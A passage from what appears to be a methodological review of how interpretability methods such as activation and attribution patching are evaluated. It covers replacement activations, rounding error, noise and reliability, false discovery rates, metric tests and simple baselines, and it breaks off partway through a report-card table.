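The overlap between the components selected for different inputs depends heavily on component size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the top 10% of components separately for each of 1,000 inputs, on six tasks and five models. With EAP-IG, a median of 89% of each input's selected components recurred on at least half of the inputs when the components were whole attention heads and MLPs, compared with 4% when they were single neurons. Their main conclusions held under both zero and mean replacement, so the choice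 of replacement doesn't change every result.

Stable selections are not necessarily informative, however. In the same study, removing the heads and MLPs selected for one task harmed the other tasks about as much. Scores also depended on the scoring method. EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36 on the same inputs.

### Activations the network never produces

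A patched network may be in a state that no real prompt would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center. Enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any region that isn't a box aligned with the axes. Matched prompts therefore don't guarantee natural activations, because a combination of natural parts can be unnatural.

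Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part. Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case, using a small network with three hidden units in which a positive total means class A. They take class-B activations and add the average difference between the two classes, which should turn them into class A. For one of the two class-B inputs, the total rises from 0 to 0.5, as expected. But the whole increase comes from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input of either class, so the patch gives the right answer through a route the network never normally uses.

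In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could notice this in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. After a successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them.

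Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reveal which successes depended on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying them. The activations behind these successes tended to lie closer to natural ones than the activations behind genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

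A test on later layers did better. It reruns the patched network while holding each later neuron within its natural range, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when planted pathways pushed neurons outside that range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. When the whole activation was swapped between matched prompts, none did in any model or task. That is reassuring about matched prompts, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of successes that relied on planted in-range pathways. Liu and Chen also didn't test zeros or Gaussian noise, the replacements that researchers distrust most.

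Optimized interventions are riskier. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in the activations so that swapping values along it changes the answer. When planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range were present during training on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. Liu and Chen tested unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on subject-verb agreement. When they barred the search from the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes relied on out-of-range neurons.

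### Whether some replacements are invalid

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement activations is part of the task. A researcher who wants the indirect-object circuit to include the decision to output a name should use zeros. One who takes that decision for granted and wants to know how the model picks the name should use averages over similar sentences, which give a different but equally correct circuit.

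Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise wherever possible. Li and Janson argue that any harm beyond what the optimal constant causes is due to spoofing, so it is not evidence of the component's importance.

Miller and colleagues are right about the choice between zeros and averages, but their argument doesn't justify using noise to study how a network normally operates. Restoring the early head that has a negative effect under noise does make the disrupted network worse. But researchers want to know what the head does in the ordinary network, where it helps, so the measured effect has the wrong sign for their purpose.

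Li and Janson's argument depends on what "importance" means. In the 3x + 2 example, replacing the constant component with the optimal constant has no effect. Zero is the correct effect if importance means carrying information about the input, but someone who plans to delete the component needs to know the effect of replacing it with zero.

Whether a replacement activation is valid depends on the claim being tested. Grant and colleagues reach the same conclusion about unnatural activations. Claims about how a network normally computes something need the strictest conditions, because the patched network must still work in its usual way. Activations from matched prompts meet these conditions better than zeroed activations or noise, but they also produce the most shared zeros.

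### When a method and its ground truth share a replacement

A method that uses the same replacement as the ground truth has an advantage that may have little to do with its quality. In Li and Janson's data, a method that measured zero-replacement effects perfectly would have a rank correlation of 0.59 with the matched-prompt effects, and one that measured mean-replacement effects perfectly would have 0.825. A flawed estimate of the matched-prompt effects could easily beat both. If the ground truth used zeros instead, the perfect zero-replacement method would score 1. MIB's comparison of replacements has the same bias.

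A method and its ground truth should sometimes use the same replacement activation. Attribution patching estimates the effect of one particular change in activation, so a test of its accuracy must measure that same change. Otherwise, the mismatch would count as an error by the method, as happened to ACDC on the compiled programs. But when the replacements match, a high score shows only that the gradient predicts the effects of that replacement, not that the top-ranked components would matter under another one.

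Using the same prompts for the method and the ground truth is a separate problem. Suppose each of 1,000 components raises the output by 1 on a random half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Every component's average effect over the whole task is zero, but the averages over ten prompts differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.32. If a method predicts the effect on each prompt perfectly, its average scores over ten prompts have a correlation of 1 with the measured averages on those prompts and about 0 with the measured averages on ten new ones (own arithmetic). The correlation of 1 fairly measures how well the method approximates patching, but the method's ranking doesn't help find components that matter to the task.

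## Repeated measurement: noise, thresholds and false positives in the true effects

Even when a component's positive and negative effects cancel over the whole task, its measured average is rarely exactly zero. If each effect is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average over 100 random prompts is exactly zero only 8% of the time, and over 1,000 prompts only 2.5% (own arithmetic).

Effects are still exactly zero where the intervention changes nothing, and these zeros can affect which scoring method does better. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small classifier to predict film-review sentiment from learned features of GPT-2 small. They then scored the features using SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, and compared scores for each sentence with scores averaged over many sentences. Many candidate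 features were inactive on any one sentence, so setting them to zero had no effect. With these features included, the average Spearman correlation with measured effects was 0.41 for the sentence-level scores and −0.27 for the averaged scores. Among active features alone, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, respectively.

### Rounding error

Repeating a run under identical conditions usually reproduces its rounding errors instead of revealing them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* exposed them by running texts through a small Qwen model, first alone and then in batches of 32. The table shows how much the gap between the two highest logits changed.

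| Number format | Standard deviation of the change | Smallest non-zero change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bf16 | 0.084 | 0.0625 |
| fp16 | 0.0105 | 0.0078 |
| fp32 | 0.000012 | 0.000001 |

This check can also give false reassurance. In a related model, changing the batch size altered more than half of the gaps for texts of 256 tokens but none for texts of 512 tokens.

The smallest bf16 change matches the spacing rule in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), which says that values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If the logits are in that range, a true effect of 0.02 on one prompt will usually be measured as 0 or 0.0625. Averaging over varied prompts can recover the true effect, because about a third of the measurements should be 0.0625 (own arithmetic).

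Larger logits make the problem much worse. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Pythia-70M's logits have a median of 1,061 and that the top two differ by a median of 0.73. Near 1,061, bf16 values are 8 apart, so most patching effects on that difference would disappear or come out far too large. Storing the weights in bf16 but doing the arithmetic in fp32 restored almost all of the model's lost accuracy.

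Rounding error can also distort small differences between large activations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) combined activations from four versions of a model to measure how two fine-tuned skills interfere. In bf16, the interference looked almost the same in every condition, between 0.0101 and 0.0116. When Zhu recomputed it in fp32, it ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0040, and 75% to 90% of the bf16 measurement was rounding error. Zhu later required identical runs to agree exactly and estimated a noise floor by shifting stored activations by half a rounding step. Both checks would suit patching too.

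Rounding can also affect attribution patching's scores, because they are computed from gradients. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared early-layer gradients in bf16 and fp32 for five image prompts on Gemma-4-12B. The cosine similarity between the bf16 and fp32 gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, was between −0.20 and 0.37.

### Ranking the noise

Once noise breaks the ties among zeros, rank correlation mostly measures how well a method's ranking matches the noise. With 1,000 components, ten of them important, Spearman's correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. A method that orders all ten correctly also scores only 0.03 on average, so random scores would score higher than it about a quarter of the time (own arithmetic).

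*Same Probe, Different Numbers* found a milder version of this reordering when it compared each text's ten nearest neighbors by activation before and after a change of batch size in bf16. The old and new lists overlapped by 0.95 on average, even though the overall arrangement of the texts hardly changed.

### The attenuation formula

For Pearson correlation, a classical formula gives the cost of noise in the measured effects. Let t be a component's average effect over the whole task, x = t + e its measured effect, and y the method's score. Suppose the noise e averages zero and is unrelated to both t and y. Then

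Cov(x, y) = Cov(t, y)

Var(x) = Var(t) + Var(e).

The noise leaves the covariance alone but increases the variance of the measured effects. The reliability of those effects is the share of their variance that is real, r = Var(t) ÷ Var(x). Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of x and y gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √r.

Suppose again that, of 1,000 components, one has an effect of 10, nine have an effect of 0.5 and 990 have no effect, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The true variance is 0.102 and the noise variance is 0.010, so reliability is 0.91 and a perfect method would get a Pearson correlation of about 0.95. Without the largest component, reliability would be 0.18 and a perfect method would get 0.43 (own arithmetic). High reliability can therefore come from a single component, even when the measurements of all the others are mostly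 noise.

To estimate reliability, a researcher can split the prompts into two random halves, measure every component's effect on each half, and correlate the two sets of effects. If that correlation is c, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the full set as 2c/(1 + c). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this method to study how irrelevant context changes language models' answers. The halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on one benchmark, which implies a reliability of about 0.84 for the full data (own arithmetic). If an interpretability method's scores are noisy too, the expected correlation between the measured scores and effects is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

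A good prediction can agree with one half of the data better than the other half does. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a language model's predictions about ideology correlated at 0.47 with half of the human respondents, while the two halves correlated at 0.35 with each other. The predictions contain no sampling noise, so their correlation with one half has a ceiling of √0.35, or about 0.59 (own arithmetic).

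### Retraining noise in data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how individual training examples affect a model's outputs. To test it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and compare the predicted outputs with the actual ones, usually by Spearman correlation. Retraining on the same subset with a different random seed changes the output, so these measured effects are noisy too.

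Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the attenuation formula as

observed correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the noise variance divided by the signal variance and R is the number of retrainings per subset. They estimated a median λ of 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. For the image classifier, a single retraining per subset would preserve only 48% of the true correlation, and the customary five would preserve 77% (own arithmetic).

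They correct for this by retraining at least twice on each subset, estimating the noise from the differences and subtracting it from the observed variance. With two retrainings per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-retraining score just as accurately with two to five times fewer retrainings in total. The correction applies to Pearson correlation, so they convert the result with a formula that assumes the predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution:

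Spearman = (6/π) × arcsin(Pearson ÷ 2).

Across 220 settings, the average deviations from this relationship were below 0.006. The approximation probably works because each output combines small contributions from thousands of training examples, which tends to produce a bell curve.

Sparse patching effects are far from normally distributed. For the method that estimated all ten important effects exactly and gave the rest small scores, the formula converts a Pearson correlation of 0.999 to a Spearman correlation of 0.999, but the actual Spearman correlation was 0.17 (own arithmetic).

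Applying the attenuation formula directly to ranks is also risky. In the example with a reliability of 0.91, the ranks from two repeated measurements would have an average correlation of only about 0.03, because noise reorders the 990 zeros each time. An estimate of that correlation would be negative about one time in six, and the formula would then require the square root of a negative number. Even a perfect correction would return 0.17, the value for exact zeros, rather than 1 (own arithmetic).

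The formula's assumptions can fail in other ways. Noise can only move the top-ranked component down, so errors in rank depend on the true rank. When the method and the ground truth use the same prompts, shared noise can raise the correlation. Vary and colleagues avoid shared noise by using separate random seeds for the predictions and the retrainings.

### The threshold for "important"

To label components from their measured effects, a researcher must decide how large an effect must be to count. Suppose 20 of 10,000 components have real effects, and the researcher labels as important every component whose measured effect differs from zero at the 5% significance level. About 499 of the other 9,980 will pass by chance. Even if all 20 real effects pass, they make up only about 4% of the components labeled important.

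These false labels would make good methods look useless. A method that ranks the 20 real components first and the rest at random would have an AUROC of about 0.52. The table shows what happens under stricter rules, assuming all 20 real effects still pass (own arithmetic).

| Rule | p-value cut-off | Expected false positives | AUROC of the perfect method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% for each component | 0.05 | 499 | 0.52 |
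| False discovery rate of 10% | about 0.0002 | 2.2 | 0.95 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.000005 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false positive, but it also means missing weaker effects. If the correction missed ten of the 20 real components, the perfect method's precision at 20 would be about 50%.

Rules based on the spread of the effects have the same problem. If all the effects were normally distributed noise, six or seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would still pass Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of two standard deviations (own arithmetic).

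With enough prompts, even a negligible real effect will also differ significantly from zero. A more useful test is to choose the smallest effect size that would matter, δ, and compare each component's confidence interval with it. A component is important if its whole interval lies above δ or below −δ, and unimportant if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. The rest are undecided, and computing AUROC with and without them would show how much they affect the result.

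### False discovery rates and knockoffs

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the components a procedure selects. To control it at 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m components from smallest to largest and finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m. It then selects the components with the k smallest p-values.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that this procedure is valid when tests are independent or positively related. Patching effects measured on the same prompts share noise and may be negatively related, since one component can raise the output on prompts where another lowers it. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, but for 10,000 components its cut-offs are about ten times as strict (own arithmetic).

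Xie and Al-Moubayed tested 15 correlations between scores and the effects of changing 116 features. Six remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but three of those are the same result, because three of the scoring methods are mathematically identical for the simpler of their two classifiers.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but is built without the labels the researcher wants to predict. If a feature is no more useful than its knockoff, its apparent link to the labels may be due to chance.

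Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences through Pythia-70M and recorded the learned features in one layer:

1. Of the layer's 32,768 features, the study kept the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. It generated a knockoff for each one.
3. It trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. It subtracted the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its original's weight, giving a difference W.
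5. It found the lowest threshold T at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −T) ÷ (the number with W ≥ T) was at most 0.1.

Step 5 works because an irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative values is roughly the number of large positive values due to chance. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the procedure limits false positives but doesn't measure how many real features it misses. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If irrelevant features are equally likely to have a positive or negative W, at least about 152 features, or 30%, should be relevant (own arithmetic).

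The study also reports that the selected features' average W was 5.4 times the rejected features' average absolute W. Selecting the features with the highest W guarantees a gap of this kind. Even with pure normal noise, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2 (own arithmetic).

The 10% guarantee applies to an average over repeated studies, so this list could contain a higher share of false positives. The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs accurately resembling the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but learned features are zero on many texts and positive on the rest. Two of the ten highest-ranked features were active on less than 7% of sentences. The initial filter had removed 98% of the layer's features, including any that were rare but important.

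Above all, the study tests whether features are associated with sentiment labels, not whether changing them affects the model's output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) gives an example where the two differ greatly. Of 24,576 features in GPT-2 small, 146 differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers on 300 indirect-object prompts, after a strict correction for multiple testing. The feature with the largest difference responded to "the keys" as the object being handed over, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object. Yet setting the feature to zero on those prompts reduced the number of correct answers from three to two. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five random seeds, this feature had the largest difference only once.

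Keeping only the components that pass a threshold also exaggerates their measured effects. Suppose a component's true effect is three times its standard error. The component will pass the Bonferroni cut-off for 10,000 components only about 6% of the time, and when it does, its measured effect will average five standard errors (own arithmetic). Measuring the selected components again on new prompts removes this bias.

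*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that ordinary estimates can also mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go. For example, adding prompts until a component becomes significant produces more false positives than the stated significance level allows.

### Relative error near zero

Relative error is undefined when the true effect is exactly zero. If noise makes the measured effect nonzero, relative error can be computed but is meaningless. Suppose a component has no effect and a method gives it a score of 0.02. If the measured effect is 0.01 because of noise, the relative error is 100%. If it is 0.001, the same score has a relative error of 1,900%.

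Averaging the relative error over more components doesn't make it stable. For noise centered on zero, each halving of the distance from zero roughly halves the chance of a measurement that close but doubles the relative error. Each halving therefore adds about the same amount to the expected relative error, and the total grows without limit. In practice, the average depends on whichever component's measurement happened to be closest to zero.

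Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which divides by the estimate, has a similar weakness. One version of their rule for choosing which estimates to correct treats the score as infinite when the estimate is zero. As written, the rule flags every case where the estimate and the true effect are both zero, even though those estimates are exactly right.

Relative error is safe for components whose effects are clearly above the noise. For the others, absolute error in the units of the output is easier to interpret.

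### How many prompts and components

The number of prompts needed depends on how much a component's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Let δ be the average effect and s its standard deviation across prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number required is about

[(z + 0.84) × s ÷ δ]²,

where z is 1.96 for a single test at the 5% level and 4.56 after Bonferroni correction for 10,000 components (own arithmetic).

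| δ ÷ s | Prompts for one test | Prompts for 10,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32 | 117 |
| 0.2 | 197 | 731 |
| 0.1 | 785 | 2,923 |

Méloux and colleagues reported that exact edge effects in GPT-2 small often had a δ ÷ s of about 2, so a few dozen prompts may be enough for many of them. Components whose effects mostly cancel need far more prompts.

Overall averages need fewer prompts to stabilize than individual effects do. Zhang and Wang found that their estimate of how much the curvature correction reduces error stabilized after 10 to 15 prompts. That estimate pools hundreds of heads, so 15 prompts may not be enough to rank the heads or decide which belong in a circuit.

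Using more prompts does not compensate for having few important components. With only ten important components, recall can only change in steps of 0.1. A correlation of 0.5 among them has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86 if we treat them as a random sample. Narrowing that interval to 0.2 on either side would take about 57 components (own arithmetic), more than such a small circuit has. Testing a general claim that one method orders components better than another therefore requires several tasks or models.

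The bootstrap can also provide uncertainty intervals, based on how much a result varies across many resamples of the data. For patching, researchers should resample prompts, keep the effects of all components together for each prompt, and recalculate every average before recalculating the correlation or AUROC. Zhang and Wang do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. However, they give their main ranking measures without intervals, so readers cannot tell how easily a head near the edge of the circuit might change rank.

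The 144 heads of GPT-2 small are the whole population, not a sample, so resampling them does not estimate sampling error. Each head would be missing from about 37% of resamples, including the head with the largest effect, so the interval would mostly show how much the result depends on that one head.

Treating every measurement of a component on a prompt as independent can make confidence intervals much too narrow. Zhang and Wang have about 21,000 such measurements for the heads of Pythia-410M, but from only 55 prompts. If measurements on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, a confidence interval for the average error that ignored this correlation would be about six times too narrow (own arithmetic).

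To compare two methods, the researcher should score both on the same resampled prompts and calculate the difference each time, so that variation common to both cancels. If many prompts come from the same template, the researcher should resample whole templates, since near-copies add little new information.

Even a correct bootstrap is biased when effects are noisy, because resampling adds more noise to the data. In the example with a reliability of 0.91, if the scores stay fixed, the resampled correlations would average about 4% below the original correlation (own arithmetic). The bias is worse for rank correlations among near-zero effects, where the bootstrap interval can exclude the original value. Measuring the effects again on new prompts avoids this bias.

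## Tests of the metrics: planted errors, simple baselines and what to report

Researchers can test a metric much as they test a method, using a case where they know the answer. They start with scores that match the true effects exactly, add one known error and measure how much the metric falls. A harmless change should barely affect the metric.

Suppose ten of 1,000 components have effects of 1 through 10, the other 990 have zero effect, and a method's scores equal the true effects. Every measure in the table then starts at 1 (own arithmetic).

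| Change to the perfect scores | Pearson | Spearman | AUROC | AP | Precision at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five important components (effects 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) get zero | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Ten unimportant components get scores of 1 through 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The ten important components are in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
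| The 990 zeros become different scores below 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last change is harmless, yet it lowers Spearman's correlation more than any of the real errors. AUROC barely changes with ten false alarms. Pearson correlation does best here, but only because the ten effects are of similar size.

### Missing and extra labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran tests of this kind on 18 metrics that measure how well a short description, such as "pets", fits a neuron. Each metric compares how strongly the neuron activates on each input with whether the described concept is present in that input.

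Their opening example is a neuron that activates on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The description "animal" gets perfect recall, because it covers every picture that activates the neuron. "Dog" gets perfect precision, because every dog activates it. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is perfect only for "pet".

The two tests simulate these mistakes by changing labels at random. The missing-labels test deletes each of the correct concept's labels with probability one half, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept has about twice as many labels, which makes the description too broad. To pass, a metric's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, must fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons.

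Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to real neurons in eight settings, covering image and language models. They also simulated ideal neurons that activate exactly when a concept is present, using concepts that appear in as many as half of all inputs or as few as one in 10,000.

| Result | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Passed both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AP, F1 score, IoU |
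| Failed on missing labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC, mean activation difference |
| Failed on extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, Pearson correlation on a top-and-random sample |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation, Spearman correlation on a top-and-random sample |
| Borderline | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AP |

The inverse metrics treat the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction. A top-and-random sample takes half its inputs from those that activate the neuron most and half at random.

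Rare concepts caused most of the failures. Doubling the labels lowered AUROC by 0.084 when the concept was present on 10% of inputs, by 0.008 at 1%, and by 0.0008 at 0.1%. AP fell by 0.50 in all three cases.

"Failed" therefore covers two different problems. Recall does not fall when someone adds false labels, so it cannot detect them. AUROC falls, but by an amount that looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table of planted errors, the drop of 0.005 means that, on average, five more unimportant components rank above each important one, with ties counting half (own arithmetic). AUROC would still put two methods tested on the same components in the right order.

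The Spearman result for ideal neurons is probably due to mishandled ties. When both lists contain only zeros and ones, Spearman's correlation with mid-ranks equals Pearson's, so missing labels should lower both equally. But for a concept present in 0.1% of inputs, they lowered Pearson by 0.147 and Spearman by only 0.0006. The advice against using Spearman still holds for real neurons, because their activations are graded and a rare concept then pushes Spearman towards zero even when ties are handled correctly.

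In a second experiment, the team used neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer, and checked whether each metric scored correct descriptions above wrong ones. They measured success on this task by AP, which was also one of the metrics tested. Averaged over several settings, Pearson achieved an AP of 0.88, AP 0.84, AUROC 0.77 and Spearman 0.09. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but in one model, adding 1 to every activation, which should not affect the score, cut its result from 0.90 to 0.04 and left the other metrics' results unchanged.

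### What carries over to causal effects

These tests use a neuron's activations as the ground truth, not its effect on the output. A neuron could respond to every pet and still have no influence on the model's answer. Oikarinen and colleagues say that descriptions of a neuron's effect on the output are outside their framework and may need different methods.

The arithmetic of rare positives still applies when we replace inputs with components and activations with true effects. A missing label then corresponds to an important component that the method missed, and an extra label to a false alarm. The warning about sampling also applies. If false alarms make up 0.1% of components, 25 random picks will include one only about 2.5% of the time (own arithmetic), so a sample built around the largest effects will rarely reveal them.

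Pearson's first place does not carry over so easily to patching effects, which can be far more unequal than labels. Suppose one effect is 10 and nine are 0.5, and the missing-labels test deletes each from the scores with probability one half. Pearson stays at about 0.99 if the largest effect is kept and drops to about 0.10 if it is deleted (own arithmetic). Pearson would pass a test based on the average drop, even though half the time it would barely change when four or five important components are deleted.

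### Explanations built to win

A metric can pass a planted-error test and still be vulnerable to methods designed to score well on it. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) asked why, if the score measures quality, researchers don't simply search for the explanation with the best score.

One study used two common metrics to score rankings of the words that drive a sentiment classifier. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the model's prediction as words are deleted, most important first. Sufficiency is the average gap from the original prediction as words are added back in the same order, so lower is better. The study's search built each ranking word by word, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The resulting rankings scored 0.72 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.65 for LIME, the best of five standard methods,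 and 0.01 for random rankings. The search also took slightly less time than LIME.

Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search exploits the metric without finding better explanations. On four other metrics, the rankings it found came first once and third twice. On the fourth, random rankings beat every method, and the researchers traced this to a flaw in the metric.

Occlusion, which scores a word by deleting it and measuring the change, had a perfect rank correlation with the effects of deleting single words because the method and the metric compute the same numbers. Activation patching would likewise have a correlation of 1 with its own measurements.

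Zhou and Shah also retrained the classifier on data where inserted or replaced words determined the label, so they knew which words mattered. The searched rankings, LIME and occlusion all found short insertions perfectly. When the clues were replaced words throughout the sentence, the searched rankings had a precision of 0.60, below SHAP's 0.65. An advantage of known-circuit models is that researchers can keep the correct answer hidden from an explanation method, so the method can't optimize for it.

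Later evidence was worse for the same two metrics. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores without changing the explanations. They trained a detector to recognize texts with words removed, and on those texts they made the model give whatever confidence would raise the score. On film reviews, comprehensiveness for one method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed the same. Random explanations of the altered model had a combined score of 0.77, compared with 0.37 for LIME's explanations of the unaltered model.

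This doesn't refute Zhou and Shah, who did not modify the model, but it shows that the scores depend on how a model treats corrupted texts, which its behavior on normal texts does not determine. Circuit faithfulness has the same weakness, since researchers measure it with most of the network replaced. A team that tunes a method on one faithfulness score should test it on effects it did not use for tuning, preferably with another kind of replacement.

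### Calibration in gene research

Biologists have a similar problem when they predict how altering one gene changes the activity of thousands of others, most of which barely respond. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on predictions of known quality. One poor prediction was the average of all altered cells, regardless of which gene had been altered. The good prediction, called a technical duplicate, used half of the cells with a given alteration to predict the other half.

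On one dataset, ordinary squared error ranked the duplicate last. The duplicate came from only 32 cells, and its noise on thousands of unresponsive genes outweighed its accuracy on the few that responded. Giving more weight to genes that distinguish one alteration from the others put the duplicate first. But with these weights, wrongly predicting an effect on an unresponsive gene adds little to the error.

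The choice of metric has affected a larger dispute over whether deep learning predicts the effects of gene perturbations better than simple baselines do. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* states its finding in its title. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes such findings to the metrics, after comparing 13 of them on 14 datasets. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the question open and advises choosing metrics to suit the intended application. Calibration alone can't settle the question, because a metric that separates a very good prediction from a useless one may still rank two middling ones wrongly.

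Two further checks are easy to copy. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the predicted changes among the genes and found that two common distance measures did not change at all, because they compare only the overall spread of values. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) varied k, the number of top genes counted. Between 50 genes and the largest cut-off, the method with the best precision changed in 86.7% of comparisons. Much of this came from software that copied one prediction across many rows, which a significance test then treated as independent cells. Researchers should fix k in advance and also check what determines the length of each gene list.

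For patching, a second set of effects measured on different prompts serves as the duplicate. If a metric ranks this second set below a crude baseline, the metric is unsuitable for the data. Each component's average effect on other tasks serves as the all-cell average. A method that scores no better than this average has probably found components that matter regardless of the task, such as GPT-2 small's first MLP.

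### Four simple baselines

| Baseline | Score for each component | What it means if a method does no better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | A random number, redrawn many times | Luck could explain the result |
| All zeros | 0 | The method's errors on unimportant components cancel out its successes |
| Layer average | The average absolute true effect in its layer | The method may know only which layers matter |
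| Activation change | The length of d, √Σdᵢ² | The gradient adds nothing to knowing which activations changed |

None of these needs extra patching runs once the true effects are available.

Random scores show the chance level and how much it varies, which matters most when few components are important. The all-zero baseline is mainly for error measures, but it also tests the software. With 1% of components important, it should give an AUROC of 0.5, an AP of 0.01 and an undefined correlation. A rank correlation near 1 would mean the program breaks ties by file order.

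Scoring each component by its layer's average effect can give a high AUROC. If the network has ten layers of 100 components and all ten important ones are in the same layer, this baseline has an AUROC of 0.95, higher than Method B's 0.90. Its AP is only 0.10 (own arithmetic). Every component in a layer must get the same average. Leaving each component out of its own average would rank the layer's components in reverse order of effect, because removing a larger effect lowers the average more.

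Computing the metric within each layer also removes differences between layers. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) computes its metric within each gene, because some genes respond to almost everything and can dominate a pooled score.

The activation-change baseline, which is attribution patching without the gradient, tests how much of a score comes from shared zeros. In the fifteen-token example, where 60% of the activations were identical on both prompts, it would get a Spearman correlation of about 0.92 with absolute effects even if the sizes of the remaining changes were unrelated to the effects. Attribution patching should beat this baseline both across all components and across only those where d is not zero. Some layers have larger activations than others, so it is also worth trying the change as a fraction of the layer's typical activation.

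### A report card for Methods A and B

Suppose a researcher measures all 1,000 components on 100 matched pairs of prompts, which takes 100,000 patched runs. As before, Method A ranks 20 unimportant components above the ten important ones, and Method B ranks nine important components first and the weakest last. All ten important components are in one layer. Method A's 20 false alarms always contribute the same amount to the output, so they have an effect only when the researcher replaces them with zeros. Method B ranks these 20 just above the important component it missed. The weakest important component falls below the threshold in a quarter of the bootstrap resamples, and nothing else changes (all values are our own arithmetic).

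| Item | Method A | Method B | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact zeros in effects; in scores; shared | 99%; 0%; 0% | 99%; 0%; 0% | None after the full measurement |
| Spearman (attainable range −0.17 to 0.17) | 0.165 | 0.138 | None after the full measurement |
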